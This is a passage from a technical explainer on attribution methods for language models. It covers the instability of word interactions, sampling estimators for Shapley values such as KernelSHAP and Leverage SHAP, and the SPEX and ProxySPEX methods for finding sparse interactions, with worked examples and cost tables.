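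Changing the fixed background can also change the interactions. The trivial wording changes that Qin and colleagues tested (see the previous section) were all of this kind. When the model's answer changed, about half of the salient interactions changed sign, and only 2.7–6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. In individual cases where the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of them were still unstable. Qin and colleagues interpret this as the models' sensitivity to prompts. It also means that the explanation of a single answer can depend on wording that seems irrelevant.

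In reply, Chen and colleagues claim only that the interactions are faithful to how the model combines the chosen words, not that they cover everything it does with the prompt. Their test on 15-token sentences had no background, and a small set of interactions still matched the outputs. In the fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues argue that fewer than ten important pieces of text are often enough to capture how a language model reaches its prediction. They also argue that a small selection is enough to study the general distribution of interactions, such as how many have low order. A researcher can also use whole phrases or sentences as variables, which covers more of the prompt but does not measure the interactions within each phrase or sentence.

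These replies are more convincing for studies of general patterns than for explanations of individual answers. Even if a few pieces of text determine an answer, ten randomly chosen words may not include them. A researcher can check this by running the model on the full prompt, then with the ten words masked, then with the whole prompt masked. If masking the ten words barely changes the output but masking everything changes it a lot, the main causes are probably among the other words.

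### Different starting points give different interactions

The result of the search for the best split can depend on the initial values of γ. Chen and colleagues ran the search twice on the same model and sentence, using different random initial values, and compared the 100 strongest interactions of each type.

| Model | Overlap of AND interactions | Overlap of OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
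| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

They summarise this as only 21% overlap, which is the highest of the four results. Ten variables give 1,024 possible sets, and two random selections of 100 would overlap by 9.8% on average, so the lowest result is barely better than chance. Many interactions near the bottom of each top 100 are probably weak, and their ranking may be arbitrary. But in an example from BERT-large, even the five strongest interactions differed between the two searches.

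The searches must have either found equally good solutions or stopped too early. The penalty is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions, so it is convex, and every local minimum (a solution that small adjustments can't improve) is also a global one. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the searches end in different local minima. Equally good solutions do exist, since a single word's effect of 2 can be an AND interaction of 2, an OR interaction of 2, or 1 of each, all with the same penalty. An exact linear-programming solver would rule out stopping early, but it would still have to choose among equally good solutions.

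The group addresses this by extracting interactions from several models together. For each set of words, the new penalty counts only the strongest effect among the models. If one model has a strong interaction, the others can have the same one without increasing this penalty. A smaller penalty on all the effects discourages redundant interactions. In one example with the two BERT models, 25 of the 50 strongest interactions were shared, compared with 16 under the sparsity penalty alone. The improvement was smaller for larger language models, whose interactions were already more similar.

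This remedy doubles the number of runs if the second model uses the same ten variables, and it makes the explanation of one model depend on the choice of the other. The new penalty also favors agreement between the models, so shared interactions should increase somewhat. The comparison doesn't show that repeated searches on the same models now give the same result.

The June 2026 study applies the sparsity penalty to each model separately. This is reasonable because the study measures agreement between models, which the joint penalty would inflate. But some of the differences it finds between models may come from the search for γ.

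### Do interactions belong to the whole network?

As mentioned in the first section, Zhang and colleagues claim in the August paper that interactions belong to the whole network and transfer better than neurons do. They also acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are only one possible way to represent what a network has learned.

The group's evidence for transfer between inputs comes from images and 3D shapes. They collected the 100 most frequent salient interactions for each type of object. These covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a typical photograph of a face with glasses, and 68.7% in a typical 3D model of a motorbike. Every face was divided into the same nine parts, such as the nose and chin, so the same combination could recur in every photograph. Prompts don't have matching parts, so the result may not extend to language models.

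The evidence for transfer between language models is mixed. In the June study, pairs of newer models shared 2 to 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 were specific to one model. The shared interactions accounted for 61–77% of the output score, but the calculation adds up positive and negative effects before comparing shared with non-shared interactions, so non-shared effects that cancel out contribute little to the total.

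Circuit researchers could reply that the August paper has no comparable measurement for neurons. Chen and colleagues cite Dravid and colleagues (2023), who identified convolutional kernels (small pattern detectors in image models) that expressed similar concepts in different networks. This suggests that at least some internal components have counterparts in other networks. Circuit researchers also study attention heads and learned features, which might transfer between models even if individual neurons do not.

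Researchers could test directly whether an interaction depends on the whole network by disabling one attention head at a time and measuring the interaction again. For "Eiffel" and "Tower", each measurement takes four runs, so testing all 1,024 heads in the running example would take 4,096 runs, or less than three minutes on the GPU. If the interaction nearly vanished without a few particular heads and barely changed without any of the others, those heads would be a good place to start looking for its circuit. If no single head made much difference, the interaction could be spread across the network, or several heads could be performing the same function.

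## Estimating Shapley values by sampling subsets

The Shapley value is a variable's average effect over all orders of unmasking, so a researcher can estimate it from a random sample of orders. The estimate's accuracy depends on how many orders the researcher samples and how much the variable's effect differs between them, not on how many orders exist. Similarly, a poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters is about as accurate in a country of one million people as in a country of a hundred million.

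Harsanyi dividends don't have this advantage. A dividend of k variables is the sum of 2ᵏ signed outputs. Sampling can estimate their average, but converting the average to the sum multiplies the error by 2ᵏ. For 20 variables, an error of 0.01 in the average becomes an error of about 10,000 in the dividend.

### Sampling random orders

*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) describes the simplest method, permutation sampling. The method unmasks the variables one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. It estimates a variable's Shapley value as its average change over a random sample of orders, instead of all of them as in the exact definition.

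Each order gives one measurement for every variable. Each order takes only n − 1 new runs, because all orders start with the same fully masked prompt and end with the same full prompt.

In the earlier example "not very good", if the two sampled orders are "very, good, not" and "good, not, very", then "not" changes the output by −4 in the first and −5 in the second, so its estimate is the average, −4.5. The estimates for "very" and "good" are 1 and 3.5. The exact values for "not", "very" and "good" are −2.67, 0.83 and 1.83, so two orders are too few for accurate estimates. The estimates still add up to the correct total of 0, because the changes within any order add up to the difference in output between the full and the fully masked prompt.

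The method is unbiased because all six orders are equally likely, so the estimates would average out to the exact values over many repetitions. The typical error of a single estimate is σ/√m, where m is the number of sampled orders and σ is the standard deviation of the variable's changes across all orders. Each additional decimal place of accuracy therefore takes a hundred times as many runs. For "not", σ is 1.7, so the typical error is 0.17 after 100 orders and 0.017 after 10,000.

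### How many orders are enough

Maleki and colleagues also calculate how many orders guarantee a given accuracy. If the smallest and largest changes that a variable can make differ by r, its estimate will be within ε of the exact value with probability at least 1 − δ when

m ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²).

If the output is the probability of "Paris", each change lies between −1 and 1, so r is 2. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence then requires 738 orders. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) extends this kind of guarantee to all variables at once by adding up their chances of a large error, which replaces 2/δ with 2n/δ. The number of orders needed is then 1,337 for 20 variables, 1,659 for 100 and 2,120 for 1,000. It grows slowly with n, but the number of runs in each order grows in proportion to n.

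These numbers allow for the worst case, in which a variable's changes swing between the two extremes. A second formula from Maleki and colleagues, m ≥ σ²/(δε²), uses the actual standard deviation of the changes, σ. If σ is 0.1, 20 orders are enough for one variable at the same accuracy and confidence. Researchers rarely know σ beforehand, and for log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, they usually don't know r either. They can estimate σ from the sampled orders, but the resulting error margin is only approximate.

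### A test with 20 players

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared permutation sampling with exact Shapley values. They ran simulations in which language models act as consumers or traders, and asked which actions had caused an extreme event such as a market crash. The players were the 20 actions that four agents took over five time steps. To mask an action, the researchers replaced it with a safe default and ran the simulation again.

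The measure of accuracy is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the five language models tested.

| Sampled orders | Economy simulation | Financial market simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.931–0.976 | 0.663–0.969 |
| 100 | 0.972–0.986 | 0.950–0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.991–0.997 | 0.995–0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.995–0.999 | 0.999–1.000 |

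Tang and colleagues chose 1,000 orders, which take about 20,000 simulations, or 2% of the roughly one million that exact values need. At a similarity of 0.99, the error is still at least 14% of the overall size of the scores (the square root of the sum of their squares), which is enough to change the ranking of the weaker actions. At 0.999, this minimum falls to 4.5%. The result comes from simulated risk rather than the log-odds of a token, so a prompt of 20 words may need more or fewer orders.

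### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator in the SHAP software library, treats the problem as a regression. It looks for one score φ(i) per variable such that adding up the scores of the visible variables predicts the output as closely as possible. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, write the quantity to minimise as

sum over sets S of w(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − sum of φ(i) for i in S]²,

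where w(S) = 1 ÷ [C × |S| × (n − |S|)] and C is the number of sets of the same size as S. The sum leaves out the empty and full sets. Instead, the scores must add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the full and fully masked prompts. With all the other sets included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

For "not very good", the six remaining sets have equal weights. Because the scores must add up to 0, the output of 4 for "very good" implies a score of −4 for "not". The output for "not" alone implies −1, and the average of the two is −2.5. The same calculation gives 1 for "very" and 2 for "good". These three averages add up to 0.5, and subtracting a third of that from each gives the exact Shapley values of −2.67, 0.83 and 1.83.

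For longer inputs, KernelSHAP draws a random sample of sets, with probabilities proportional to w(S), and solves the regression for those sets only. Each run helps to estimate every score. Solving the regression takes roughly m × n² operations for m runs and n variables. Even with 40,000 runs and 1,000 variables, this is less than 1% of the operations in one forward pass in the running example.

### Getting more accuracy from each run

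One simple improvement is paired sampling. Whenever the software samples a set, it also samples the opposite set, which swaps the visible and masked variables, so every variable is visible in exactly half of the sampled runs. In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing cut the squared error of their own estimator by a factor of roughly four or more.

Musco and Witter's estimator, Leverage SHAP, also changes which sets the software samples. The weights in KernelSHAP favour sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. Leverage SHAP samples by leverage scores, which measure how much each data point can influence a regression. Computing these scores normally requires going through all 2ⁿ sets, but here each score is simply 1/C, where C is the number of sets of the same size. The software can therefore pick a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random set of that size.

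Leverage SHAP is guaranteed to fit the full regression nearly as well as the exact Shapley values do, using a number of runs roughly proportional to n log n. On eight standard datasets, it had about half the squared error of the SHAP library's optimised version of KernelSHAP. However, the guaranteed accuracy of the scores themselves depends on how well a sum of separate contributions can describe the model. Strong interactions make the estimates worse for the same number of runs.

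Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, deal with this by fitting a more flexible function f, made of decision trees, to the sampled outputs. Software can calculate the exact Shapley values of such trees without running the original model. The method then samples only the remainder:

φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f).

If f predicts the outputs well, v − f is small, and so is the sampling error. To keep the estimates unbiased, the software divides the runs into ten parts, trains f on nine of them, uses the tenth for the correction, and repeats this for each part.

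The comparison of estimators used eight tabular datasets, with 40 runs per variable. The last column of the table gives the root-mean-square error relative to the length of the list of scores.

| Estimator | Average relative squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Decision trees plus correction | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

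The squared error of permutation sampling is 11 times that of the tree method. Since squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, permutation sampling would need about 11 times as many runs to be as accurate. But Witter and colleagues explained random forests, which are made of decision trees, to obtain exact values for datasets with 30 or more variables. This may favor a tree-based estimator, and the advantage could be smaller for a language model. With very few runs, the trees also learned too little and did worse than KernelSHAP.

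*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to interactions. The correction reliably improved scores for single variables but sometimes made higher-order interactions less accurate. The paper's upper bound on the correction's variance grows as nᵏ⁻¹/m for interactions of order k, where n is the number of variables and m is the number of runs. For triples among 100 variables, m would have to be well above 10,000 before the correction could be expected to help.

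### The price in the running example

The table gives the number of runs and the time on one GPU.

| Method | 20 variables | 100 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling with the guarantee above | 25,405 runs (17 minutes) | 164,243 (1.9 hours) | 2.1 million (1 day) |
| Permutation sampling with 1,000 orders | 19,002 runs (13 minutes) | 99,002 (1.1 hours) | 999,002 (11 hours) |
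| Regression methods with 40 runs per variable | 800 runs (33 seconds) | 4,000 (2.7 minutes) | 40,000 (27 minutes) |

Computing exact Shapley values for 20 variables would take 12 hours. With sampling, a researcher can score every token of the 1,000-token prompt in about half an hour, but the errors for language models may differ from the 1–4% measured on tabular data.

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect whether five models, including o3 and Llama-3-70B, answer exam questions correctly. It sampled 200 subsets per question, or two runs per variable, whereas the smallest budget that Musco and Witter tested was five runs per variable. Averaging the signed effects over 285 questions reduces noise, but the paper ranks adjectives by their mean absolute effect, in which random errors don't cancel. Noise may therefore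 explain some of the differences between the models' rankings, which were almost uncorrelated across model families.

### What word scores hide

More samples bring the estimates closer to the Shapley values, but even exact Shapley values don't reveal interactions, because they divide each interaction among single words. Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose the model's positivity score is 0 with "never" and "fails" masked, −1 with only "never" visible, −2 with only "fails" visible, and 3 with both visible. The words' separate effects add up to −3, so their interaction is 6. Each word's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half the interaction, which gives 2 for "never" and 1 for "fails", so "fails" appears to be praise even though it lowers the score on its own. Kang and colleagues report that methods that score single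 words give both words positive scores in this review.

In a less obvious case, GPT-4o mini was given a version of the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle, in which the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. The Shapley values attributed this response to the two occurrences of "trolley". The interactions attributed it to a combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

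*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) proposes measuring how much each variable changes another variable's score. In the paper's example, the output is x₁ + x₁x₂². If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 2, with a baseline of 0 for both, the Shapley values are 3 and 2, even though x₂ has no effect on its own. The method separates the 1 that x₁ contributes alone from the 4 that needs both variables. It recalculates the scores on many masked inputs, so it takes more runs than computing the scores alone.

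### Shapley values are poor predictors of masked outputs

Adding up the Shapley values of the visible words gives a simple surrogate for the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) notes that SHAP scores used this way can have an R² below zero on randomly masked prompts, which is worse than always predicting the average output.

A sparse linear fit called LASSO does much better. It also gives each variable one coefficient, but it chooses the coefficients to minimise the squared prediction error on random masks plus a penalty on their absolute sizes, which sets many of them to zero. LIME, an older explanation method, also fits a sparse linear function, usually giving more weight to masked samples that resemble the original input. Sarpong and Commey describe KernelSHAP as a special case of this approach, with the Shapley weights and no penalty.

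Much of the difference comes from the weights. With 100 variables, about 96% of random masks leave between 40 and 60 variables visible. KernelSHAP puts only about 8% of its weight on sets of those sizes, and nearly 20% on sets with just one variable visible or just one masked. LASSO trains on the same kind of masks that the test uses, and its coefficients don't have to add up to the full difference in output.

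The ten redundant words from the discussion of high-order dividends show how large the effect can be. The output is 1 if at least one word is visible and 0 otherwise, so each word's Shapley value is 0.1. A random mask leaves about five words visible, so the Shapley values predict an output of about 0.5, but the actual output is almost always 1. Across all masks, the R² of these predictions is about −280. None of the error comes from sampling, because these Shapley values are exact.

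The best unpenalized linear fit has an R² of only 0.01, because the output hardly varies, and it gives each word a coefficient of about 0.002. A reader might conclude that none of the words matters, although masking all ten changes the answer completely. The Shapley values are more useful here because they are meant to divide the total effect of the input fairly among the variables, even when several are redundant. A low R² doesn't mean that this division is wrong. But a researcher who wants to predict the model's behavior when part of a prompt is missing should use a surrogate fitted for that purpose.

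Butler and colleagues fitted LASSO to as many as 8 × n × log₂(n) runs. For 100 variables, that is about 5,300 runs, or 3.6 minutes in the running example. On film reviews, question-answering tasks and captioned images, LASSO's accuracy stopped improving as the number of runs grew, because a sum of single-word effects can't represent interactions.

### Training a network to give the answer

Researchers can also avoid thousands of runs by training a small network in advance to predict Shapley values. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that process both images and text. After training, each explanation takes two runs of the main model and one of the small network, and is computed 187 times as fast as with KernelSHAP. However, the training examples are themselves KernelSHAP estimates. If each one takes as many runs as the explanation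 it replaces, the method saves computation only after the researcher has explained at least as many new prompts as the training used.

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network that computes exact Shapley values in a single forward pass. Each internal unit responds only to a fixed set of input variables, and its activation becomes zero if any of them is masked. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' activations, so each unit's activation times its weight is its contribution to the Harsanyi dividend of its set. Dividing each contribution equally among the variables in the set gives the Shapley values. This takes at most about one extra operation for each pair of variable and unit, which is negligible compared with the forward pass.

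Chen and colleagues built HarsanyiNets for tabular data and images, but not for language. An ordinary transformer doesn't meet the conditions for a HarsanyiNet, because attention mixes information from all earlier tokens and masking one of them rarely reduces an activation to exactly zero. A HarsanyiNet trained to imitate an existing language model would give exact Shapley values for the imitation, but these could differ from the original model's values.

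## Finding a few strong interactions without listing them all

Sampling works for Shapley values because each one is an average, and interactions can be averages too. The Harsanyi dividend measures the joint effect of "not" and "good" with all other words masked, but a researcher can also measure this effect with other words visible and average the results. In "not very good", the joint effect is −4 with "very" masked and 0 − (−1) − 4 + 0 = −3 with "very" visible. The average, −3.5, is the pair's Shapley interaction index. In longer inputs, the index averages the joint effect over every possible set of other visible words, giving each set size the same total weight.

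### Estimators that list every candidate set

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) rewrites this index so that every run helps estimate every interaction. For pairs, an output counts positively if both words or neither are visible, and negatively if only one is. The output for "very good" therefore helps estimate all three pairs in the phrase. Permutation sampling gets much less information from each run, because a random order helps estimate interactions only between words that are next to each other in it.

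*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces the random error further. For each candidate set, it groups the outputs by which members of the set are visible and by how many other variables are visible. Outputs within a group tend to vary less than outputs overall, so estimating the group averages takes fewer runs. On an image cut into 16 patches, 5,000 runs gave pairwise scores that looked almost identical to the exact ones, which take 65,536 runs.

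*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. It fits a surrogate with one coefficient for every set of inputs up to a chosen size and defines the interactions as the coefficients that fit best. Fumagalli and colleagues found this regression more accurate than SHAP-IQ on film reviews of 14 tokens, but less accurate on artificial functions of 30 variables.

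All three methods store at least one number for every candidate set. SVARM-IQ stores 2ᵏ × (n − k + 1) averages for each set of k variables. Across all triples, that is 127 million averages with 100 variables and 1.3 trillion with 1,000.

The limit of about 20 input variables that Kang and colleagues give for such methods is approximate. In their own tests, regressions on all interactions up to order 4 ran on inputs of up to 15 variables, while regressions up to order 3 ran on up to 31 and regressions on pairs ran on up to 63. Studies of accuracy are also limited to small inputs because measuring the error requires exact values, which take 2ⁿ runs for n variables.

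### The Fourier basis

Kang and colleagues developed SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) to avoid listing the candidates. It describes the output with Fourier coefficients instead of dividends:

F(T) = (1 ÷ 2ⁿ) × sum over all sets S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S).

In words, F(T) is the average of all the outputs, after reversing the sign of those in which an odd number of T's members are visible. For "not very good", the coefficients are:

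| Set | Dividend | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.375 |
| not | −1 | 1.375 |
| very | 0 | −0.375 |
| good | 3 | −0.875 |
| not, very | 0 | 0.125 |
| not, good | −4 | −0.875 |
| very, good | 1 | 0.375 |
| not, very, good | 1 | −0.125 |

Any output is the sum of the coefficients, with the sign reversed for every set that has an odd number of visible members. Multiplying a coefficient of order k by (−2)ᵏ gives the set's average joint effect, with all backgrounds weighted equally. For "not" and "good" this is 4 × (−0.875) = −3.5. The Shapley interaction index has the same value here because there are only two backgrounds.

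The squared coefficients, excluding the empty set's, add up to the variance of the output across all masks. In this example, the coefficients for "not", "good" and their pair account for 92% of the variance, so a surrogate with just these three and the overall average would have an R² of 0.92. SPEX relies on Fourier sparsity, meaning that a few coefficients account for most of the variance even when there are hundreds of variables.

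Noise in the outputs causes larger errors in dividends than in Fourier coefficients. As explained earlier, a dividend of order k has a variance of 2ᵏ × s², where s² is the variance of the error in one output. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all 2ⁿ outputs, so its variance is s² ÷ 2ⁿ at every order. With ten variables, the typical error is s/32 for every Fourier coefficient, but for dividends it rises from s at order 0 to 32s at order 10.

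The smaller error isn't an advantage in itself, because the coefficients are smaller too. The dividend of the full set is simply its Fourier coefficient times (−2)ⁿ, so the two have the same relative error. What helps is that the noise is equally small everywhere. Software can pick out the strong coefficients with a single threshold and set the others to zero, which removes most of the noise. It can then convert the rest into dividends:

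I(S) = (−2)^|S| × sum of F(T) over all sets T that contain S.

This conversion still amplifies errors, but only those in the few coefficients that remain.

### How SPEX identifies a coefficient

Suppose a model has four input variables, A, B, C and D. Its output is 5 when A and C are both visible or both hidden, and 1 when only one of them is visible. B and D have no effect. The only non-zero Fourier coefficients are 3 for the empty set and 2 for the set of A and C. SPEX has to find these two coefficients from the model's outputs.

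The method first gives each variable a random label of b binary digits. Here b is 1, and A, B and D get the label 1 while C gets 0. This produces two masks, one that hides everything and one that shows A, B and D. The outputs are 5 and 1, so half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 2.

Each of these two results is a bin, the sum of eight of the sixteen coefficients. The half-sum adds the coefficients of the sets with an even number of members labelled 1, and the half-difference adds those of the sets with an odd number. The 2 in the second bin could therefore come from any one of eight sets, or from several of them together.

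To find out which, SPEX applies shifts, each of which switches chosen variables between masked and visible in every mask. This reverses the sign of each coefficient whose set contains an odd number of the shifted variables.

| Shifted variable | First mask shows | Output | Second mask shows | Output | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 5 | A, B, D | 1 | 2 |
| A | A | 1 | B, D | 5 | −2 |
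| B | B | 5 | A, D | 1 | 2 |
| C | C | 1 | A, B, C, D | 5 | −2 |
| D | D | 5 | A, B | 1 | 2 |

The sign changes for A and C, so the coefficient belongs to the set {A, C}, and its value is 2. This took ten runs instead of sixteen. With longer labels of b bits, there are 2ᵇ masks and 2ᵇ bins, regardless of the number of input variables.

Shifting one variable at a time would take n shifts, so SPEX shifts groups of variables together. For example, with seven variables numbered in binary from 001 to 111, it could use three shifts, one for each digit. Each shift changes every variable whose number has a 1 in that place. If a bin contains only the coefficient of variable 5, the sign changes for the first and third shifts, giving 101, which is 5 in binary. But the pair of variables 1 and 4 gives the same pattern, so three shifts can't identify pairs.

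A BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, provides enough further groups to tell all sets of up to t variables apart, using about t × log₂(n) shifts. Some signs will be wrong because the bin also contains weak coefficients and noise. The decoder is certain to recover the set if its order plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, this allows three wrong signs for a pair but none for a set of five. SPEX improves on this somewhat by trying again with the least certain signs reversed.

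Two strong coefficients in one bin usually produce a pattern that matches neither. SPEX therefore repeats the procedure with three independent sets of labels, because coefficients that share a bin under one set often fall into different bins under another. When SPEX identifies a coefficient in one bin, it subtracts that coefficient from the corresponding bins under the other sets. A bin that had two strong coefficients may then have only one, which SPEX can identify. Kang and colleagues call this process message passing, and it continues until SPEX finds no new coefficients.

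### The number of runs

With C sets of labels, the number of runs is C × 2ᵇ times the number of shifts, or about

C × 2ᵇ × t × log₂(n).

Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, which gives about 25,000 runs for 100 variables and 38,000 for 1,000. The actual numbers are higher, at 31,488 and 43,008, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths and SPEX also needs the unshifted masks. In the running example, these runs take 21 and 29 minutes. For inputs of 13 variables or fewer, testing all 2ⁿ masked samples takes fewer runs than the formula gives for SPEX.

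The number of runs grows slowly with n only if b stays the same, but b has to grow with the number of strong coefficients. If 100 strong coefficients fall at random into 256 bins, each has a 68% chance of being alone in its bin, and a 97% chance of being alone under at least one of the three sets of labels. With 1,000 strong coefficients, these chances fall to 2% and 6%, so message passing has few isolated coefficients to start from. Doubling the number of strong coefficients requires about twice as many bins, which adds 1 to b and doubles the number of runs.

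A few dividends can also produce many Fourier coefficients. One AND interaction of order 5 has 32 coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of its five variables. Ten such interactions with no variables in common would have more coefficients than one set of labels has bins.

### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. They also tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 questions each from DROP, which requires reasoning such as counting over a paragraph, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. For these questions, the value function measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. The input variables were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two datasets. The table shows the average R² on 10,000 new random masks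 per input.

| Task | Input variables | SPEX | Best fit without interactions | Fit with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | not feasible |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | not feasible |
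| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

SPEX improves on single-word scores throughout, but its results are often close to those of a regression on all pairs where that regression is feasible. On HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, the regression did slightly better. Kang and colleagues suggest that a refined version of SPEX would first check whether listing all the candidate interactions is feasible.

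SPEX found 370 coefficients on average for the shortest film reviews but only 82 for the longest. The R² also fell, from 1.00 to 0.71, so the lower count doesn't mean that models use fewer interactions on long texts. The unexplained 29% of the variance may be spread over many coefficients too weak for SPEX to separate.

People have marked the sentences needed to answer each question in HotpotQA, so the dataset can be used to check SPEX independently. In an example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. On shorter inputs, where third-order regressions were feasible, SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than the regressions did, with fewer runs.

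### ProxySPEX uses decision trees

ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, replaces the designed masks and the decoder with an ordinary machine-learning model:

1. Run the language model on random masks, with each variable equally likely to be masked or visible.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which takes no further runs of the language model.
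4. Keep the strongest coefficients and, if this improves predictions on held-out runs, re-estimate their values by regression.

A decision tree runs a series of checks on which variables are visible and then gives a prediction. Gradient boosting trains each new tree on the errors left by the previous ones and adds up the predictions of all the trees.

For "not very good", a small tree might first split on whether "good" is visible. If "good" is masked, the tree predicts −0.5, the average output for the four inputs in which it is masked. If "good" is visible, the tree then splits on "not" and predicts 3.5 when "not" is masked and −1 when it is visible.

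The software extracts the coefficients from the bottom of the tree upwards. At each question, half the sum of the two branches goes to the existing sets, and half the difference goes to the same sets with the new variable added. The question about "not" gives (3.5 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1.25 for the empty set and (3.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.25 for "not". Combining these with the −0.5 at the question about "good" gives:

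- none: (−0.5 + 1.25) ÷ 2 = 0.375
- good: (−0.5 − 1.25) ÷ 2 = −0.875
- not: (0 + 2.25) ÷ 2 = 1.125
- not, good: (0 − 2.25) ÷ 2 = −1.125

The first two are exactly right. The other two are off by 0.25 because the tree does not split on "not" when "good" is masked. The next tree could correct this error.

Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set from the trees, for both film reviews and image captions. An explanation can therefore be fairly short even though the trees may contain thousands of questions.

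### The hierarchy assumption

Decision trees are good at finding interactions that build on simpler effects. At each step, a tree chooses the split that most reduces its error, so it finds an interacting pair most easily when at least one of the two inputs has an average effect of its own.

To check whether language models have this structure, Butler and colleagues define the direct subset rate. For each set of variables with a strong coefficient, they compute the share of the sets formed by removing one variable that also have strong coefficients. The rate is the average of these shares. For example, if the strong sets are the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, then {1, 3} scores ½ because {1} is strong but {3} is not. The other three sets score 1, so the rate is 7/8. On samples from the film-review and image-captioning tasks, the rate was consistently above 80%.

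Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier basis itself. Suppose "Eiffel" and "Tower" have an AND interaction of 2 and no separate effects. The pair then has a Fourier coefficient of 0.5 and each word alone has one of −0.5, so the direct subset rate is 100%. A high rate therefore shows that each word in a strong interaction changes the average output, which lets trees make useful splits on single words, but it doesn't show that the words also matter separately when everything else is masked.

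The evidence also covers only 20 samples, and the coefficients come from SPEX surrogates that had already reached an R² above 0.9. Surrogates would be less likely to reach that level on inputs with many high-order or weak interactions.

### What ProxySPEX saves

Butler and colleagues use a × n × log₂(n) runs, with a between 2 and 8. They base this on results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and on the assumption that the number of strong coefficients grows in proportion to n. They present it as a rule of thumb rather than a guarantee.

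| Method | 20 variables | 100 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sets of up to three variables | 1,351 runs (55 seconds) | 166,751 (1.9 hours) | 167 million (79 days) |
| SPEX, with b = 8 and t = 5 | 21,504 (15 minutes) | 31,488 (21 minutes) | 43,008 (29 minutes) |
| ProxySPEX, with a = 2 | 173 (7 seconds) | 1,329 (54 seconds) | 19,932 (14 minutes) |
| ProxySPEX, with a = 8 | 692 (28 seconds) | 5,315 (3.6 minutes) | 79,726 (54 minutes) |

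In tests on film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The table doesn't show this ratio at 1,000 variables because it holds b constant for SPEX while the ProxySPEX budget grows with n. If the number of strong coefficients grows in proportion to n, SPEX would need more bins too. The inputs in these tests had at most 512 variables, so the tenfold reduction may not extend to longer ones.

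The tests covered film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256–512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64–128 sentences, and captioned images with 60–85 words and patches. For the two question-answering tasks, the paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix lists one with 3 billion. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful than LASSO, the sparse fit without interactions, and the gap widened with more runs. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the higher run counts.

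ProxySPEX reduced the total time by a smaller factor than the number of runs, because training the trees also takes time. It was about three times as fast as SPEX with DistilBERT and about five times as fast with CLIP, a larger model that matches images with text. The longer each run of a model takes, the more the total time should depend on the number of runs. Butler and colleagues have also applied the method to attention heads.

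### From trees to interaction scores

A surrogate that predicts outputs well doesn't necessarily score individual interactions accurately. In May 2026, Thies and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP, which estimates Shapley interactions and Banzhaf interactions, the averages that weight all backgrounds equally. It also trains gradient-boosted trees on the masked outputs, but calculates the interaction scores directly from the trees.

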